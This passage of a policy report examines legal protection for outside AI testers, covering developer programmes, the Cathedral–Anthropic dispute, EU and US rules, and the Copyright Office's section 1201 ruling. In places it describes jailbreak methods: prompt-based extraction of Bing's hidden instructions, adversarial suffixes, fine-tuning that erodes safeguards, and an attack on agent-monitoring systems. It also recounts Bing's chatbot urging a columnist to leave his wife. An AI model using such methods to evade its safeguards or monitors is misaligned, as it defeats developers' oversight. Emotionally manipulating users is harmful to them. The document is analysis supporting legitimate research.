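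These rules and the ban on withdrawing protection afterwards are fairer to researchers than most company policies, but the guide names nobody to settle disputes. Best practice is also better established in conventional security work, which has had decades to develop it, than in tests of what a chatbot will say.

No leading AI developer appears to have announced adopting the text. HackerOne's press release lists Anthropic as a customer, but this shows only that Anthropic uses the platform. The entries for both safe harbours are blank in the record of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme from 7 May 2026. CyberScoop asked Anthropic and OpenAI for comment in January, and neither had responded by publication.

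The uptake of HackerOne's older text, the Gold Standard, gives a rough idea of how fast such promises spread. It launched in 2022, and in May 2026 pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it on 171 of the 590 programmes its researcher account could see, or 29 per cent. Only 56 of the programmes declared an open scope. pwnkit did not publish its raw data, and the count leaves out companies that wrote their own safe harbour, such as Anthropic, whose text promises less than HackerOne's.

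| Promise | Treats research as authorised | Waives conflicting terms | No legal action by the company | Help if someone else sues | Covers model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Will make the authorisation known | No, security flaws only |
| HackerOne's AI text, 2026 | Yes | In part | Yes | Will support the researcher | Yes |
| Anthropic's bug bounty, May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if Anthropic judges that she acted in good faith | Not stated | No |

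### The developers' own programmes

Anthropic's public bug bounty pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model are out of scope. Anthropic asks people who find such problems to email them in with enough detail to reproduce them, but the safe harbour in the bounty rules refers to researching and disclosing vulnerabilities under those rules. It is doubtful whether this protects someone who emails in a jailbreak. The usage policy that took effect in November requires prior authorisation to attempt one, so a person who reports a jailbreak without it could be admitting to a breach of contract.

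Researchers who want permission to attack the model's safeguards have had to use separate programmes. In 2024 Anthropic took applications for an invitation-only bounty from experienced AI security researchers and from people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. In the later bounty for unreleased classifiers, Anthropic asked for "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat the safeguards across many forbidden requests. These tests are useful, but Anthropic chose the target. A researcher who wanted to know whether Claude gives worse medical advice in Bengali than in English would have had no reason to apply.

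OpenAI runs a network of outside red teamers selected from applicants. According to CyberScoop, the company commissions the work and can choose which members do it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Because OpenAI directs their testing, they are not independent researchers in the sense used here. OpenAI also takes applications for a second programme, which is for research on safety and misuse. OpenAI's public bounties, including the one for safety problems that it opened in March, are easier to enter but restrict which findings count.

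Anthropic also gives some organisations models with fewer safeguards. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their software before a wider release. The initiative, Project Glasswing, had grown to about 200 firms by June, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. US intelligence agencies also took part. Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that the model identified weaknesses in highly secure government systems during a joint exercise.

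Since 9 November, Anthropic has offered one underlying model in two forms. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Those organisations mostly want a capable tool for securing software or studying disease. Mythos access can help an evaluator see what the model does without its usual safeguards, but Anthropic did not design the scheme around people who want to investigate Anthropic.

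Applicants do best if they have a record in security or biology, an organisation behind them and a project that fits a programme the developer already runs. An artist, a journalist or a student with an odd result is unlikely to fit. Others are excluded because of where they live or their nationality, regardless of competence. Anthropic's bug bounty is closed to people who live in countries under US sanctions, and in June the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June and, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), restored them on 1 July. Even a foreign researcher with Anthropic's approval would have lost access during those weeks. Little is known outside the companies about how many applicants they refuse, or why.

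Even if a developer chooses users carefully, other people may gain access to a powerful model. Within weeks of the first Mythos release, Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across the 40 companies had probably been able to use the model, which made a leak almost inevitable. When a developer grants access to a large company, it is in practice granting access to many people it has never assessed.

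### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 showed how much two parties can disagree even when written rules exist. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours through third-party software. Its draft report, which *The Washington Post* reviewed, described access to meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models.

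Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In a statement quoted in Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic added that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours would then cover only the successful part of the attempt.

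Cathedral says its research was authorised. It says it worked within Anthropic's disclosure programme, reported its findings to Anthropic and the software suppliers, and kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, treats the authorisation as a fact, whereas Le Monde Informatique attributes the claim to Cathedral. Anthropic partly disputes Cathedral's account. The fullest report is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which is in Chinese and based on the *Post*'s story. It relays Anthropic's complaints that Cathedral did not fully follow the bounty rules, did not truthfully disclose everything it did inside the systems, and exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

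The rules published in May, if they still applied in October, support neither side completely. They require researchers to go no further than is needed to prove that a flaw exists, and Cathedral's "absolute minimum" seems to be the same standard. But they also forbid researchers to access the content of communications or other stored data, except by accident, or to retain any of it. Deliberately opening one Slack message to prove a flaw might therefore meet the first requirement but would break the second. Neither company has published a log of what Cathedral's agents opened and kept, so it is unclear whether Cathedral complied.

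The disclosure rules raise a similar problem. Researchers must report any data they reach inadvertently, so if the report was incomplete, as Anthropic alleges, that would be a serious breach. They also need Anthropic's written permission before telling any third party about a flaw. The *Post* had a draft of Cathedral's report, and a senior official told the newspaper that it had circulated within the government. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic had agreed to either disclosure. Telling the suppliers was probably allowed, since the rules let researchers report similar flaws in other organisations' services. But Anthropic could not give permission on the suppliers' behalf to test their software.

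Cathedral also had commercial reasons to publicise a success. It sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, has contracts with at least three federal agencies, and has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. The rules require testers to act for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting flaws, but security firms routinely advertise what they discover, and few would qualify if that counted against them. The finding seems to have been real. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the software company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s invitation. According to 凤凰网, he concluded that Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. A useful result does not prove that the researchers followed the rules, but people would be discouraged from reporting useful results if a safe harbour disregarded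 them.

Cathedral tested a company's defences rather than its model's behaviour, so this was security research, which has the oldest customs and the most settled definitions. Disagreements about permission to test a model's behaviour will probably be harder to resolve.

### When the company under test picks the testers

The main objection to voluntary authorisation is that it gives control to the party with the most to lose from a bad result. The developer decides who may test, which systems they may touch and, under rules like Anthropic's, when they may publish. Stanford HAI argues that outside research is essential so that AI companies do not "grade their own homework", but a company that chooses its testers still partly controls its own evaluation.

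This can happen without any wish to hide faults. A safety team with 20 places to fill will naturally choose people whose work it knows and whose questions match its plans. In a talk on the 2024 safe harbour proposal, also titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker says that researchers get explicit permission only through the companies' selective access programmes, which skews who is represented. Some testers also worry that a company they offend will not hire them later, which gives them a reason to be gentle even after the company has granted them access.

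Defenders reply that competition and concern for reputation discourage developers from misusing their power over permission. HackerOne expects that as safe harbours spread, researchers, customers and perhaps regulators will demand them, and that skilled testers will prefer programmes that display a safe harbour badge. A developer that turns testers away also risks having the public discover its faults after release. Public pressure has had some effect. OpenAI widened its legal protection after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues.

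In 2023 seven leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included letting outsiders test their products before release. Although their reputations were at stake, Stanford HAI later found that they had carried them out unevenly, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*.

Reputation can restrain a developer only if outsiders learn what it has done. If a model has no published faults, customers cannot easily tell whether testers looked and found nothing or never got permission to look. Competition works better for bug hunters, who can take their skills to whichever company treats them well. But a researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous advice cannot find out by testing a product from a rival with friendlier terms.

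## Protecting only vetted or accredited researchers

Supporters of vetting want a regulator, or a body that a regulator supervises, to approve testers against published criteria before they start. Only approved testers would get protection. Supporters want to avoid two problems with other approaches. If developers choose their own testers, they can leave out the ones they fear, and if a court judges good faith afterwards, testers don't know while they work whether they are protected.

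The EU already vets researchers who want data from social media companies. Several American laws and bills set criteria for people who check AI developers, but most of these people are auditors the developer must hire, not researchers pursuing their own questions.

### The case for deciding in advance

Approval gives researchers certainty. When Facebook's lawyers wrote to Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, the researchers could only argue that their project deserved protection. A regulator's decision naming the project would have settled most of that argument before they collected any data. Approval would also help cautious universities, because their legal offices can read an approval letter more easily than they can predict how a judge will interpret "good faith".

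Accreditation gives the public somebody to hold responsible. A customer who leaks a dangerous method may have little to lose except an account, while an accredited organisation has staff, contracts and a status that the accrediting body can take away. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose tiered accreditation for auditors of the leading developers, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it. They also want safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practice. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would probably seek accreditation, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they are also among the few people who have done this work.

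Vetting also gives developers a reason to trust outsiders with access they could not safely give everyone. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic could hardly have offered that access, or a model with its biology safeguards switched off, to any customer who claimed good intentions. A law requiring such access would need a way to decide who gets it.

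### Vetted researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, is the fullest working example. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to "vetted researchers". The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or assess what the companies do about them. Article 40 covers AI models only where they are part of such a service.

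An applicant must belong to a research organisation, which usually means a university or a non-profit institute. The Act's preamble also includes civil society groups that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission. A freelance artist does not qualify, and a newspaper would have difficulty qualifying.

The researcher must also be independent from commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. A security start-up such as Cathedral would probably fail the independence test however good its work was. Disclosure is a milder requirement, because it lets the regulator and readers judge whether a grant might have influenced the result.

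The data security condition requires the researcher to describe the technical and organisational measures that will protect personal and confidential data. She must also show that the access and time she requests are "necessary for, and proportionate to, the purposes of their research" (quoted in Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). She must commit to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time, subject to the privacy of the platform's users.

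Most of these conditions would suit AI testing reasonably well, but necessity would be harder to show. A researcher who wants two years of advertising records can say why she needs them, but a red teamer often cannot say which prompts she will need until she has seen how the model responds to the first few hundred. Vetted status also covers only the research described in the application. If a tester approved to study election misinformation noticed that the model was giving out strangers' phone numbers, she might need a second approval to investigate. A rule for AI could base approval on a type of risk and a set of precautions instead of a fixed plan.

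The national regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision, and for many of the largest platforms that country is Ireland. A researcher elsewhere in the EU can apply through her own country's regulator, which makes an initial assessment. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it lacks the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. Facebook could therefore have objected to Edelson and McCoy's request, but it could not have refused them for being critics. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar procedure for disputes between AI evaluators and developers, with a neutral arbitrator making the final decision.

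The detailed rules for vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025. In December, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter. One of the three grounds was that X had obstructed researchers, partly through terms of service that barred eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. The Commission had preliminarily found in October that Meta and TikTok also made access to public data too burdensome.

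All three cases concern a second, lighter route in Article 40. It covers data that anyone can already see on the platform, requires no prior approval from a regulator, and is open to researchers from non-profits as well as universities. These researchers must still meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and necessity. The X decision is therefore evidence that a regulator can override terms of service that block research, but not evidence that vetting works. It also came almost two years after the Commission opened its case, a long wait for researchers.

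Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data, but it does not generally stop platforms from suing them. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot built into a social network could not rely on it for protection from a lawsuit.

### The EU code's promise not to retaliate

The EU has separate rules for evaluators of AI models in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models, those classed under the AI Act as posing systemic risk.

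One of its appendices, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, skill in evaluating models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. A developer doesn't need external evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable.

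The chapter's measure on monitoring models after release matters most for a safe harbour. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and must publish their criteria for assessing evaluators' applications. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, so the promise covers both lawsuits and account closures.

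To keep this protection, evaluators must not

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer has expressly allowed it;
- intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law (if they do reach such data, they may collect only what is necessary, may not spread it, and must delete it as soon as the law allows);
- intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security;
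- use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or others, though disclosure under an agreed policy does not count as a threat;
- ignore the developer's published disclosure procedure, which normally may not hold up publication for more than 30 business days.

An evaluator can check nearly all of these conditions before she starts. Unlike the American test, the list does not require her to use her findings "primarily" for safety, and the word "intentionally" protects her if something goes wrong by accident. The list is a better conduct test than the Justice Department's, although it is part of a scheme that covers only selected people.

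The promise is strong, but the developer chooses who receives it. The developer writes the criteria, receives the applications and decides what number of evaluators is adequate. It could turn away a persistent critic and still say it had kept its promise, because it owes the promise only to evaluators it has admitted. Under Article 40, an impartial regulator would choose the researchers, but the article offers them only data.

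### How American laws and bills define an evaluator

American lawmakers have started from the developer's duty to submit to checks, so they define who does the checking. Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire a third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance with the Act's safety requirements.

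The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, the most capable class. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. No public body checks any of this in advance, so in practice the developer decides who is competent, though it faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to obtain an independent audit.

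The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would copy the Illinois test for an annual compliance audit and add a stricter one for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government. An auditor would check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, while a licensed verifier would also judge whether the plan is adequate. Supporters at the Foundation for American Innovation like this arrangement because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law.

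To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding, and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. The Commerce Department would have to find every part of the plan adequate. It would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress would get a yearly report on whether verifiers were still independent, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

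Two states have passed similar laws. Kalkar and colleagues report that California lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers but does not require developers to use one, and that Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five verifiers.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, has the weakest test. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay them if the fee stayed the same whatever they found. They would not need a licence, but on discovering an imminent risk they would have 72 hours to tell the department. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

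| Design | What the evaluator must show | Who decides whether she qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, annual auditor | Demonstrated competence; no financial interest on either side | The developer that hires her |
| FRONTIER Act, annual auditor | The same | The developer that hires her |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Independence from the AI industry; an adequate plan and qualified staff | The Commerce Department |
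| California SB 813, voluntary status | Expertise, independence and documented methods | A state agency |
| Anthropic's draft | Registration; pay that does not depend on the result | The evaluator herself |

The draft seems inconsistent with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls on developers to engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated that framework into legislative language but did not contain everything Anthropic wanted to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, but it has made no such specific promise about the evaluators.

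A light test has some advantages. Few people can do this work, so a slow or strict licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire. A small group with a new method could start work as soon as it registered, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would first have to persuade officials that its whole plan was adequate. But registration shows only that an evaluator exists, which seems to give a prosecutor, a court or a rival company little reason to trust her more.

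### What the American texts do about liability

Under these designs, only the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would clearly get a shield, and it is not the kind a tester needs. Suppose a verifier approves a developer's safeguards and the model later helps somebody kill 60 people in an attack. The victims' families could not sue the verifier for missing the danger unless they proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the Act and the department's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The exception for wilful misconduct also covers only death and serious physical injury, so a business that lost a billion dollars could not sue even a verifier that had deliberately ignored the danger.

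The bill's predecessor, a U.S. House discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would also have given verifiers immunity except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. In Connecticut, the legal benefit goes to the company under review, which can use its verified status as evidence in civil cases.

This immunity addresses a concern typical of insurers and accountants, that a professional who signs off on something dangerous will be ruined if it goes wrong. It does not cover breach of contract, closed accounts or charges of unauthorised access. A licensed verifier has less need of protection from those, since the developer must let it in or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The annual auditor under the same bill also has a right of entry, but no immunity. In Illinois, the engrossed Act gives auditors neither this kind of immunity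 nor protection from the other risks.

Broad immunity can also create what Brundage and colleagues call a "liability gap", in which people suffer harm and nobody has to pay. They want any safe harbour to avoid this. The FRONTIER Act partly fills the gap because verifiers can lose their licences, which may keep them careful but does not compensate anyone.

### Whether approved evaluators are independent

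A public gatekeeper helps only if the people it approves are willing to report bad news. The financial rules in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act prevent the most blatant abuses, such as paying a bonus for a favourable report, but they do not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor available and rehiring her the next year. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who predicts that under Anthropic's draft auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

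Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose their own checkers in much the same way. Kalkar and three colleagues recount that banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The government had designated these agencies, but that did not prevent the problem. Kalkar and colleagues would have developers pay into a common fund, which a separate administrator would use to pay the evaluators it assigned. They would also stop evaluators from selling advice to companies they assess. All four belong to organisations active in AI evaluation, two of them to Humane Intelligence, so they too have a stake in how the market develops.

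Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum has set minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access. In 2025, Conrad Stosz and colleagues published separate guidance that would bar people from evaluating a company if they or a close relative hold shares in it. These rules are sensible, but a professional body can do little about a developer that prefers evaluators who ignore them.

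Evaluators can also depend on developers in ways that aren't financial. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers. The two groups often share social circles and ideas about which AI risks matter. A financially independent evaluator can still fail to ask a question because nobody she knows thinks it important. Strict requirements for technical experience could make this worse, since the easiest place to get that experience is inside a developer.

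The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes that government examiners check developers against binding standards at first, with accredited private verifiers joining them only when the market is strong enough to resist capture by the industry. The government would still make the final decision. This deals with the problem of who pays, but it gives one administration much control over who may examine AI. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect the approving body from political shifts, and note that it need not be a government agency.

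### The people whom vetting would exclude

The main objection is that vetting excludes journalists, artists, students and people with no institutional affiliation, who have found real faults. Whether it excludes them depends partly on the finding in question.

Most university researchers would pass vetting. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove's study of hiring websites would have made a nearly ideal application under Article 40. Edelson was a student, but she belonged to a university and had a defined project. Researchers like these would have been much better off with a regulator's approval than depending on the company they were studying.

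Reid Southen would have failed almost every test. He had no research organisation, and a regulator might well have held that he had a commercial interest in showing the faults of image generators, because they compete with him for work as an artist. His subject would not have qualified either, because the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law are about catastrophic risk, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Copies of film stills fall far below that threshold, as do most cases of biased or dangerous advice.

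The requirements might also have excluded two early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, got it to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore earlier instructions. About a week later Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, published a long conversation in which it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. Roose would have had trouble meeting the affiliation requirement. Liu was affiliated with a university, but he was trying out a new product and had no project to approve.

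Admitting more kinds of people would therefore not be enough. Even if a regulator had accepted artists and journalists on equal terms and answered every request within a month, its answer would have come too late for Liu or Southen.

Defenders of vetting can fairly reply that none of these people needed special access. They used products open to any customer and put almost nobody in danger. Vetting is for tests in which a careless or dishonest person could do serious harm, such as work on a model with its safeguards removed. Article 40 makes this distinction by requiring advance approval for access to a platform's internal data and offering a lighter route to data that is already public. A safe harbour for AI could do the same and apply only a conduct test to ordinary customers.

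The reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up the claim that *only* vetted researchers should have protection. Vetting becomes a condition for dangerous access, while another rule would protect people who type forbidden prompts into public chatbots. Most of the legal risk that outside testers face today comes from testing public chatbots in this way.

Supporters can also argue that outsiders could work through approved bodies. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist organisation, which would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include people with local knowledge and, for tests of accessibility, people with disabilities. An artist could then contribute to a study of image generators, but only if a verifier commissioned the study.

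Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act create a channel for the public to report a "critical safety incident", such as the loss of control of a model, to the government. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Neither text protects an outsider who breached a developer's terms to discover the incident, and the Illinois law's whistleblower section covers only employees.

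## The case against a broad safe harbour for AI research

Critics of a broad safe harbour question whether outside testers need protection, which supporters of good-faith tests, company permission and vetting all assume. They argue that the laws testers fear seldom apply to ordinary AI testing, so exemptions would solve little, and contracts and account bans would still stop research. They also argue that protection broad enough to cover every honest tester would help attackers and weaken companies' rights over their own systems.

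The US Copyright Office considered both arguments in 2024, when AI researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201's ban on circumventing copyright locks. The Office refused, mainly because it thought the ban probably did not apply to their work.

### The petition and the wider wording

Anyone who wants an exemption from section 1201's ban on bypassing access controls must show that the ban is harming lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will within three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a petition from Jonathan Weiss, who wanted permission to bypass these controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He asked for measures against misuse but proposed no legal text and did not speak at the hearings.

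The Hacking Policy Council proposed wording that widened the request. Its version covered computer programs on any device or network "on which an AI system operates". The purpose became research into "trustworthiness", which included discrimination, copyright infringement, sexual imagery and other harms as well as security flaws. Testers would have needed either a lawfully acquired device or permission from the system's owner or operator. HackerOne and a group of academics led by Kevin Klyman also supported a wider exemption.

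John Lynch, who headed the Justice Department's computer crime section, and Senator Mark Warner both wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register of Copyrights must consult, gave more specific support in its letter, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). According to the Register, NTIA backed an exemption for AI trustworthiness research and wanted to drop the condition about lawful devices and permission.

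Copyright owners and software companies opposed the request. The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs warned that the wording might let people bypass the protection on films, because manufacturers were building AI into disc players and televisions. A representative of Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners, said the text could apply to "any computer under the sun". The coalition also objected to using the rulemaking to create new law indirectly while legislators were still working on AI.

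The coalition's best argument was that the Office had no power to protect researchers from contract claims. Its representative told the hearing that if fear of violating a service's terms was stopping projects, "nothing else is going to matter".

### Why the Register found no circumvention

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted much of the researchers' case, agreeing that their work was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She also rejected the complaint that "trustworthiness" had no limits. One study in the record tried jailbreaks on thirteen kinds of forbidden request, including malware, hate speech and financial advice, and used much the same methods for all of them.

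The proposed exemption was for people who had the operator's permission, so it would not have helped testers whom the operator wanted to stop. Nearly all the evidence concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, which run on the company's servers and whose operators forbid the tests. Researchers who downloaded an open model such as Meta's Llama 2 could already test it without risking the loss of an account. The Register therefore considered only unauthorised testing of online generative AI services.

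Section 1201 applies to a measure that "effectively controls access to a work". A measure does this if, in ordinary use, people must supply information or apply a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. To break the law, a tester must bypass, disable, decrypt or otherwise defeat that measure without the owner's authority. The researchers thought three obstacles might qualify: accounts, rate limits and safeguards on a model's output.

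A password-protected login page is clearly an access control, so breaking into one could violate section 1201. But someone who opens a new account after a ban enters a valid password, and the login page works as designed. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. Reid Southen may have broken his contract by opening extra accounts at Midjourney, but on this reading he did not violate section 1201. The Register added that she was not approving the practice.

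A rate limit makes users wait but does not require them to enter information, so it probably does not control access in the sense section 1201 requires. Researchers said they got past such limits with software that pauses for longer each time the service returns an error. The Register thought this was closer to obeying the limit than to evading it, and noted that OpenAI's documentation shows customers how to write the code. The Register was more cautious about switching between internet addresses, which researchers also mentioned, because the record contained little evidence about it. However, one court had rejected a section 1201 claim over a block on certain internet providers because people could still reach the site through others.

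**Jailbreak prompts.** Developers restrict a model's answers with filters on text going in or out, hidden instructions added to the user's prompt, and further training. None of these requires a key from the user, and an almost endless variety of prompts gets through in normal use. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60 per cent of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them. When someone uses a jailbreak prompt, the filter still runs and the training is still in place, as with any other prompt. The model gives an answer that its developer did not want, and any penalty comes from the terms of service.

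The Register thought the closest thing to conventional circumvention was an adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random text that stops a model from refusing. But even a suffix may not disable the safeguard, just as a cleverly written prompt does not. She also doubted that fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on new data, counted as circumvention. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, so safety training is unlikely to count as an effective lock.

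Critics can also argue, based on the last statutory factor she considered, that granting an unnecessary exemption could suggest that everyone outside it was breaking the law. If Congress or the Office exempted "good-faith trustworthiness researchers" from section 1201 for typing jailbreak prompts, a company could argue that an ordinary customer who typed the same prompts had violated that section.

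### What the ruling leaves open

Harley Geiger, who spoke for the Hacking Policy Council at the hearing, and Tanvi Chopra welcomed the reasoning in a post for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. They said it might give researchers grounds to dismiss a threat to sue under section 1201 over these common methods. The council had asked for this clarification as well as an exemption, so it had reason to present the outcome as a partial win. Their reading is still fair, as long as researchers remember that the Register repeatedly limited her findings to the evidence before her and that a court could interpret the statute differently.

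NTIA and the Register already disagree about whether section 1201 covers using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. NTIA accepted that new accounts and rate limits fall outside section 1201, but it would call extracting a system prompt circumvention, because the model has been trained not to reveal it. The Register thought section 1201 was unlikely to apply even there. Kevin Liu did something very similar when he got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to disclose its instructions. NTIA's view is more plausible for system prompts than for most jailbreaks, since the tester is trying to reach existing text that the developer has hidden, whereas a request for a rude poem makes the model write something new.

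The gap is clearer for encryption. Geiger and Chopra think section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption or digital rights management for AI research that is not about security. Suppose the owner of a doorbell camera wants to find out whether its encrypted face-recognition model makes more mistakes with dark-skinned visitors. She may have to decrypt the software to test it properly. The security-research exemption covers devices that people lawfully own, but it does not clearly cover a test for bias. NTIA asked the Register to read the exemption broadly enough to include such work, but the Register declined, partly because nobody had petitioned for that change.

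The 2024 petitioners gave no examples of research on devices that contain encrypted models, so the Register of Copyrights excluded devices from her analysis. A narrower petition about encrypted models on lawfully owned products would have avoided most of her objections, because the tester would be bypassing an actual access control and would not be using someone else's server.

The Copyright Office's refusal to exempt AI security research from section 1201 does not affect liability for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a comment on the policy behind the research, which fell outside section 1201. The Register suggested that Congress might want to act.

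### Attackers, server costs and owners' rights

Someone who wants a model's help to break into a hospital network may type the same words as someone testing whether the model would help. If a law makes the developer wait for proof of bad faith before acting, the attacker can carry on in the meantime. A broad definition of research makes this worse because it gives the attacker more ways to describe the attack as research.

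Honest testers also use computers that belong to somebody else. The Register of Copyrights said she would have had "significant reservations" about NTIA's version of the exemption, since it would mainly apply to servers that researchers have no legal right to enter. She would have needed to consider the risk of abuse and the cost of answering large numbers of prompts, which might affect whether companies could keep offering free or cheap services. She called the proposal a dramatic expansion, because earlier exemptions covered works and devices that people had lawfully acquired or accessed.

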